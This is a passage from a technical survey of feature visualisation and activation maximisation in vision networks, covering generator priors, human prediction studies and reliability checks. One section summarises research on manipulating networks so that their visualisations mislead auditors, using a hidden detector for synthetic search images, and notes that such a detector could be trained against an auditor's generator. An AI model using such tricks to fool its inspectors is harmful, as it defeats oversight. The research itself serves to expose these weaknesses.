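Görgün and colleagues tested the images with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which was not used in the search. CLIP correctly classified 67% of the images VITAL made for a ResNet-50, compared with 13% for MACO, 7% for the Fourier method and 69% for real photographs. For one large vision transformer, the figures were 68% for VITAL and 4% for MACO. This is strong evidence that people could recognise the images. It is weaker evidence of what the network responds to, because an image fitted to photographs of dogs should resemble a dog even if the "dog" output responds mainly to something in the background.

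The same tests cast doubt on the figures for MACO. The ResNet-50 itself assigned only 29% of the MACO images made for it to the intended class, whereas Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised at least 82% of the images made for their ResNet. The two teams used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes (224 and 512 pixels), so MACO's results may depend heavily on such settings.

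Görgün and colleagues also ran a study with 58 people. Participants described class images in their own words, and their descriptions were closer to the correct class for VITAL's images than for the other methods' images. For hidden neurons, participants rated how well each image matched photographs that excite the neuron. Since VITAL fits its images to photographs of this kind, a high rating shows that the fit succeeded, but not that the image contains anything the photographs lack.

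### Variety without sampling

Each of these searches looks for one best image. Zhou and colleagues argue that the image that best balances high activation against a hand-made penalty may not resemble a typical photograph, for the same reason that the most probable code is not a typical code. Two techniques produce more varied images without turning the search into a sampler, which would mix slowly in pixel space.

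Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced the first in 2016 under the name multifaceted feature visualization. They clustered the training images for a neuron by similarity and started a separate search from the average image of each cluster. A search that starts from an average of close-ups is likely to end on a close-up, so the method can show different facets of a neuron, such as different views of the same kind of object. However, it requires a dataset and cannot start from a facet that the dataset lacks. Olah and colleagues judge that it had limited success.

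They prefer to optimise several images together and reward them for being different. For each image they compute a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds at the same positions:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}[x,y,i]\;\text{layer}[x,y,j]$$

The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between these matrices for all pairs of images $a$ and $b$:

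$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ writes a matrix as one long list of numbers. The search maximises $C$ together with the activations. Because the Gram matrix adds up over all positions, moving the same object to another corner barely changes it, so the images have to differ in texture or content.

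For one channel of GoogLeNet, a single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responds mainly to fur. Photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. For another channel, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars.

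Olah and colleagues admit that the diversity term can also add things unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes. The differences it produces can be unnatural too. For a channel that responds to balls, a viewer might want footballs clearly separated from golf balls, but the term does not divide them that way. The images also don't indicate proportions, because the term makes four images differ whether the neuron responds to four kinds of object or only one.

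The weight of the diversity term also needs tuning. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that the right weight can differ even between units in the same layer. For each unit, they looked for the largest weight that still produced images that activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph in the dataset. Each attempt took between 2 and 90 minutes on one graphics processor.

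### Can people predict a neuron's behaviour from the images?

Such images should be judged more by how well they help a person predict a neuron's response than by how good they look. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well they do this, using the method of Olah and colleagues on GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a channel and nine that excite it least. They then chose which of two new photographs excites the channel more. To make the task as easy as possible, the team took one photograph from the top of the channel's range and the other from the bottom.

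In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images as references and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels picked by hand for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better scores than random ones.

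Photographs may have an advantage in this task because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want to understand how a network behaves on natural images. That is fair for everyday prediction, but the main argument for synthetic images is that they isolate the cause of a response, which the task does not test directly.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test whether people understand what causes a unit to respond. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. In one copy the patch hid the region that contributed most to the unit's activation, and in the other it hid a region that contributed little. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more.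 Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye rather than its whole face should do well.

Each of five groups had 50 participants. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, and those who saw synthetic images were right about 67% of the time. Participants who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch were right 66% to 67% of the time. The synthetic images helped a little, but they had no measurable advantage over the other reference images, even in the task that should have suited them best.

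The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues extended the first task to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. They scored lower with synthetic images on every network for which the team tested both. The team left out synthetic images for the vision transformers because it found no sound way to produce them. When the two test photographs were less extreme, with the one that activated the unit more near the 99th percentile of its activations, scores with synthetic images dropped almost to chance on both networks tested.

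Even the higher scores probably overstate what people understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still did better than guessing, scoring 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer. They could still rule out the test photograph that resembled the least exciting images. This elimination does not explain why photographs beat synthetic images, because photographs still led to higher scores, 73% against 64%, when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly exciting image and no others.

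These results for synthetic images all come from versions of the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues gave the covered-patch task to 174 people, using class outputs from three networks. Participants did significantly better with MACO than with the older Fourier method, which was not significantly better than no images. No group saw photographs, so the study does not show whether MACO has closed the gap.

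Colin and colleagues showed participants photographs together with a MACO image and heatmaps of where the feature is active. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86. This is evidence that people can learn something useful from these materials together, but the scores don't measure how much the MACO image contributes.

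None of these experiments included images made by searching a generator's latent space. The best-supported conclusion is that photographs help people predict a unit's response to other photographs at least as well as pixel-based visualisations do. The experiments do not show whether more realistic synthetic images would help more, and neither do the clarity ratings for DINOv3 features, because the raters did not predict any responses.

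### Pixels, codes and diffusion models compared

The table compares the three families of methods. "By eye" marks cells based wholly or partly on the researchers' visual judgement. The figures come from different networks and computers, so small differences between them mean little.

| | Pixel search | Search over a generator's code | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Rarely photographic (by eye). CLIP recognises 4–18% of MACO's class images and 56–68% of VITAL's | DGN-AM gives natural colours and textures (by eye). A separate classifier recognises 60% of PPGN's class images | EnergyDPS scores higher than MACO on one quality measure in one DINOv3 layer, and about the same in a later layer |
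| **Variety** | Usually one composition. The diversity term adds more, some of it artificial (by eye) | DGN-AM gives nearly one composition per neuron (by eye). PPGN gives more, but measurably less than photographs | New noise gives a new image, but the proportions of different kinds of image are unreliable |
| **Cost** | 23–48 seconds per image for MACO, about 40 seconds to 3 minutes for VITAL, and up to 90 minutes per attempt at a batch with the diversity term | 200 steps per PPGN chain, each through both generator and classifier, after training the generator once | 96 seconds per image for EnergyDPS and 217 for DiffExplainer, with a pretrained model |
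| **Training data needed** | Only average frequency and colour statistics for the Fourier method and MACO. VITAL and multifaceted visualization need photographs for each neuron | A large image collection to train the generator | A large image collection to train the diffusion model, with captions if the search is over prompts |
| **Assumptions about the target network** | Gradients down to the pixels. Settings that suit one network may fail on another (by eye) | Gradients, or only responses if the search is evolutionary. The fc6 generator works best on networks similar to its encoder (by eye) | Gradients, and a useful response to the blurred image estimates of the early steps if guidance is used |

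## Does the image show the neuron or the generator?

A realistic image is easier to interpret than a noisy one, but parts of it may have nothing to do with the neuron. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues warn that a learned prior can leave it "unclear what came from the model being visualized" and what came from the prior. They place methods on a scale from unconstrained search, which tends to produce fooling images, to looking through photographs. A learned prior is close to the photographs, so it can bring back the difficulty that led researchers to synthesise images, which is telling what excites the neuron from what merely appears alongside it. A generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers on grass will tend to put mowers on grass, whether or not grass excites the neuron.

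### How a prior adds details and removes patterns

Suppose that an image consists of an object $u$ and its surroundings $v$, and that the neuron's activation depends only on the object. Weighting the prior exponentially by the activation gives

$$q(u, v) \propto p(u)\,p(v \mid u)\,e^{\beta a(u)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q(v \mid u) = p(v \mid u)$$

For any given object, the surroundings have the same distribution as in the generator's ordinary images, however large $\beta$ is. If 90% of the generator's mowers stand on grass, 90% of the mowers in the samples will too, even though grass has no effect on the neuron. A search for the single most probable image would probably return one with grass every time. If grass did excite the neuron, the share in the samples would rise above 90%. Grass in the samples is therefore evidence about the neuron only if its share differs from the generator's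 usual share.

The same weighting can remove a pattern that strongly excites the neuron. If the generator cannot produce the pattern, it never appears, however strongly the neuron would respond to it. If the generator produces it a trillion times less often than a photograph-like one, then at $\beta = 1$ its activation has to be 27.6 higher for the two to appear equally often. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss non-natural patterns that matter to the network. This loss may be acceptable to a researcher who wants to predict how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs, but it is a serious problem for one who wants to know which strange inputs could activate the neuron.

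### Why realism is weak evidence

Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty when reconstructing what a person saw from recordings of brain activity. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) describes how researchers came to treat a realistic reconstruction as a sign of a truthful one, because realistic images used to be hard to produce. The strength of that evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{realistic} \mid \text{truthful})}{\Pr(\text{realistic} \mid \text{not truthful})}$$

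Realism was strong evidence that a reconstruction was genuine when few methods could produce a realistic image by accident. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that with a diffusion model, genuine and spurious reconstructions look equally realistic. Realism is then hardly evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), the less the output depends on the brain signal, the closer it gets to a typical image of the category the system has inferred.

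Activation maximization has an advantage here because a program can measure how strongly the finished image excites the neuron. But that measurement is for the whole image. If an image of a mower on grass produces an activation of 16, we can't tell from that number how much the grass contributed.

A 2026 experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that images with different content can activate a feature almost equally. They used EnergyDPS to generate images for one SAE feature while also rewarding similarity to a text description of a great white shark. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the similarity score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed markedly. When they instead rewarded similarity to a reference picture, the images came to resemble it, again at nearly the same activation.

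They present these results as a warning against adding a second objective, but the results also apply to priors. If very different images excite a feature equally, something other than the feature must determine the rest of each image. The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a general prior does not push every image towards a shark. The experiment also shows only a few selected images.

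### Tests with altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues had a particular reason to examine their generator's influence. The earlier work on fooling images had suggested that classifiers often learn only the typical colours and textures of a class, not the overall structure of its objects. DGN-AM produced whole, well-formed objects, which they took as evidence that even the last layer of a classifier captures structure. The images would not support that conclusion if the structure came from the generator.

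To find out, they trained three classifiers with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 were ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other 1,000 contained altered photographs. For one classifier, they cut each photograph into quarters and reassembled them in random order. For another, they reordered the colour channels from red, green and blue to blue, red and green. For the last, they blurred the photographs. They then ran the search on both groups of outputs with the same generator as before, which had learned from unaltered photographs.

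The images generated for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with natural colours and sharp textures, while those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details. Within each classifier, the two groups used the same network and generator but differed in their training images. This is good evidence that the generator does not impose a natural layout, natural colours or sharpness on every neuron's image.

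The classifier had to rely on the shuffling to tell a shuffled bird from an ordinary one, so the shuffling must have had a strong effect on its output. The test therefore shows that the generator can display a property that matters a great deal to the neuron, but not whether it also adds properties that don't matter. A complementary test would train the classifier on objects placed against random backgrounds, so that the background carried no information about the class. If the search still produced ducks on water, the water would have come from the generator.

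The altered photographs also remain fairly close to natural ones. Each quarter of a shuffled bird contains ordinary feathers and edges, and many real photographs are blurred. None of the three alterations resembles the high-frequency patterns that dominate an unconstrained pixel search. Nguyen and colleagues judged the results by eye and did not count how often the alteration appeared.

One experiment split five classes by view, moving the standard views into new classes. The images for the new classes showed whole objects, while those for the remaining classes showed off-centre views and patches of texture like those from the original classifier. Since the same generator produced both sets of images, it did not determine their composition.

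However, the new classes were unusually uniform. A typical class has 1,300 photographs, so the 2% of "school bus" photographs with a standard view number only about 26. The researchers added modified copies to bring each new class to about 1,300 images, or roughly 50 versions of each school bus photograph. The test shows that DGN-AM reproduces the composition of a class whose images are nearly all alike. It is weaker evidence about a class with many compositions, for which the generator may influence which one appears.

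Changes in the images over CaffeNet's training also suggest that their content comes from the neuron. Early in training, the images for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean. By about 300,000 steps, the images had gradually changed to show the garment itself. The generator stayed the same throughout, so the change must have come from the classifier.

These results may not carry over to more realistic generators. Wang and Ponce note that the fc6 generator can produce scrambled and colour-inverted images although it was not trained on any. In their tests, it also reconstructed random photographs much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tended to produce something like an object whatever the target was. Yet BigGAN's ordinary images are far closer to ImageNet photographs, with an FID of 10 compared with 197 for the fc6 generator. BigGAN might therefore turn a neuron's preference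 for shuffled birds into an intact bird. None of the recent studies discussed here repeats the altered-class test with BigGAN or a diffusion model.

### Objects that a generator leaves out

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for objects missing from the output of generators trained on photographs of bedrooms or churches. They used a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the area each kind covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. They summarised the differences as a single distance, which was 428 for the oldest of three bedroom generators, 85 for the next and 23 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences.

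They also reconstructed individual photographs to see what happened to the missing objects. Searching the codes of such a deep generator often fails, so they searched the values at an intermediate layer instead. The later layers alone can produce every image that the full generator can, so the full generator cannot produce an object that those layers cannot. In the reconstructions, large figures and fences disappeared entirely rather than being blurred or distorted. The method reconstructed the generator's own images almost perfectly, which makes a failed search a less likely explanation for the missing objects.

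Suppose a researcher used this church generator to study a neuron that responds to fences. The search might return a convincing church with some regular stonework that activates the neuron slightly, and the researcher couldn't tell from the picture that a fence was missing.

The generators that Bau and colleagues tested were trained only against a discriminator. The fc6 generator was also trained to reconstruct individual photographs, so leaving out a person or fence would have increased its training loss. It is therefore less likely to omit whole kinds of object, although it still produces poor faces.

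A generator can also leave out the unnatural patterns that excite artificial networks most. The fc6 generator reached higher activations in artificial networks than BigGAN did, which Wang and Ponce attribute to the tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture. If they are right, searching only BigGAN's realistic objects understates the role of texture in these networks. The fc6 generator's longer code could also explain part of the difference in activation.

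### Units with several unrelated triggers

Some neurons respond to things with no obvious connection, such as ships and cars (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*). A pixel search can put several of a neuron's triggers into one picture. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) notes that images from such searches often mix unrelated objects, textures and patterns, and presents them as compelling evidence that neurons have several roles.

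A realistic prior makes such mixtures less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. A neuron has an activation of 10 for a cat's face, 10 for a car and 16 for a picture that merges the two. One in a hundred of the generator's ordinary images shows a car, one in a thousand shows a cat's face and one in a billion merges them. With $\beta = 1$, merged pictures are about 25,000 times rarer than cars in the weighted distribution, even though they excite the neuron most. About 91% of the samples show cars and 9% show cats.

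A search for the most probable image would therefore probably return a car, and the neuron would look like a simple car detector. Even a perfect sampler could give the same false impression, because the chance that four independent images all show cars is $0.91^4$, or about 69%.

Some neurons respond to varied images of a single concept rather than to unrelated ideas. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and Yosinski (2016) point out that a "grocery store" output has to respond to both rows of produce and storefronts. They generated eight types of image for this output. Here too, one realistic image would be accurate but would leave out most of what excites the neuron.

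Sampling several images for a neuron can reveal part of the mixture. Zhou and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features, and GPT-5.4 rated 74% of the features but only 28% of the neurons as at least moderately clear. They found that images for the same neuron often emphasised different textures or fragments of objects, which suggests that the diffusion prior had not hidden every mixture. But unclear images can also lower a rating, so the 72% of neurons with low ratings did not necessarily have several triggers.

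### Reliability of feature visualisation in general

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) question more broadly whether an image that maximises a unit can explain how a network handles ordinary photographs at all. Their experiments used Olah and colleagues' pixel method, so each argument needs separate consideration for generator codes.

They began by altering networks so that the visualisations would mislead. In one design, they added a small detector that distinguishes photographs from the images produced during a pixel search. When it detects a photograph, the manipulated unit copies a unit that responds to feathers, and otherwise it copies one that responds to doughnuts. So the visualisation shows a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in every practical use. The detector was 99.5% accurate, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only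 from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This trick should be harder to use against a generator search, because a generator's images resemble photographs from early on, while a pixel search starts from noise and never produces an image that looks like a photograph. If the generator's images had exactly the same distribution as photographs, no detector could tell the two apart. Current generators don't match that distribution exactly, so someone who knew which generator an auditor used could probably train a detector for its images.

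Their other design relies on visualisations usually exciting a unit far more than photographs do. They added a component that stays at zero for all natural images and becomes active only when the unit's activation is exceptionally high. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A generator search that drives activations well beyond the natural range, as XDREAM does, could be vulnerable to this. A method that keeps activations at the level of the best photographs, such as EnergyDPS, would probably leave the component inactive.

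Geirhos and colleagues then tested an unaltered network, Inception-V1. For each class, they compared the activations produced by a visualisation of the class output with those produced by real photographs of the class, in every earlier layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers, where photographs of cats were about as similar to visualisations of cats as to photographs of pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

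This result doesn't transfer directly to a generator's images, which have more natural textures and might score much higher. But a high score would be less informative for them, because the generator could produce natural fur and whiskers whether or not the target neuron depends on them, and these would activate the earlier layers in the usual way. An ordinary photograph of a cat would easily pass the test without explaining anything about the neuron. Geirhos and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient.

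Their mathematical argument applies most clearly to generator codes. They ask whether someone who knows which images activate a unit most and least, and the activation for each, can predict its activation for any other image. A guess halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the images can guarantee a smaller error.

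Suppose a unit computes a weighted average of pixel values between 0 and 1, with all weights positive. The image that activates it most is pure white and the one that activates it least is pure black, whatever the weights are. A unit that depends almost entirely on the top left corner therefore has the same visualisations as one that depends on the bottom right.

Searching codes doesn't avoid this problem, because the search still finds only the maximum of a function, $a(G(z))$. The theorem doesn't cover samples at many levels of activation, which contain more information, although a limited number of them can't determine an arbitrary function either. The theorem also concerns what anyone can guarantee in the worst case. Trained units may be more regular than the worst case, and people in the prediction studies did better than chance with synthetic images. The argument supports the advice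 of Geirhos and colleagues to use visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and to combine the visualisations with other methods, including photographs.

### Checks on a visualisation

The easiest check is to compare the neuron's activation on the generated image with its activation on the photographs that excite it most. A much lower activation suggests that the search failed or that the generator cannot produce what the neuron responds to. A much higher one means that the image pushes the neuron into a range that it may never reach on photographs. An activation in the natural range removes both concerns but doesn't identify which details of the image excite the neuron.

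The generator's ordinary output is a baseline for those details. *BrainBits* (2024) recommends such a baseline for brain decoding, where images from the generative prior alone scored far better than most people would expect. For the lawn mower, a researcher could generate mowers without using the neuron and count how many stand on grass. Only a higher share in the neuron's images would suggest that grass affects the neuron.

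A second generator can help separate the neuron's preferences from the generator's habits if it produces a different kind of image from the first. Wang and Ponce describe a site in a monkey's brain for which BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre. The fc6 generator produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place. The patch is therefore more likely to be the trigger than the object around it. Agreement is likely only in small parts like this one. On a measure of overall similarity, pairs of images for the same site averaged 0.414, barely above the 0.397 for different sites. Agreement is also weaker evidence when both generators were trained on the same photographs, as these two were, because both could have learned the same associations, such as mowers with grass.

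A search with a weaker prior avoids that problem. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) takes this approach to reconstructing images from electrical activity recorded on the scalp, comparing three ways of matching the same features: changing pixels directly, fitting an untrained generator to each target, and guiding a pretrained diffusion model. An untrained generator limits noise through its structure alone and has not learned which objects occur together. If grass appears around the mower in all three images, the diffusion model is unlikely to be its only source. Grass that appears only in the diffusion image needs further testing, since the other two methods may have failed to form it recognisably.

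The most direct test is to remove the detail and measure the activation again. If replacing the grass with gravel leaves the activation unchanged, the grass did not contribute to it in that image. If the activation falls, the researcher should make an equally large edit elsewhere, because any disturbance might lower it. The replacement also has to look natural, since a grey patch introduces edges that can affect the neuron. Repeating the edit on real photographs shows whether the effect extends beyond generated images.

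Two recent systems automate parts of this work. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes attributes a vision model may rely on and designs image experiments to test them. The agent then scores its explanation on new images and starts again if the explanation fails. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates images of a proposed concept and measures the share that activate the neuron strongly. A high share is evidence that images of the concept excite the neuron, but the cause may be something else the generator tends to include in them. A high share also doesn't rule out other triggers, so a neuron that responds to both ships and cars could get a perfect score for "ship".
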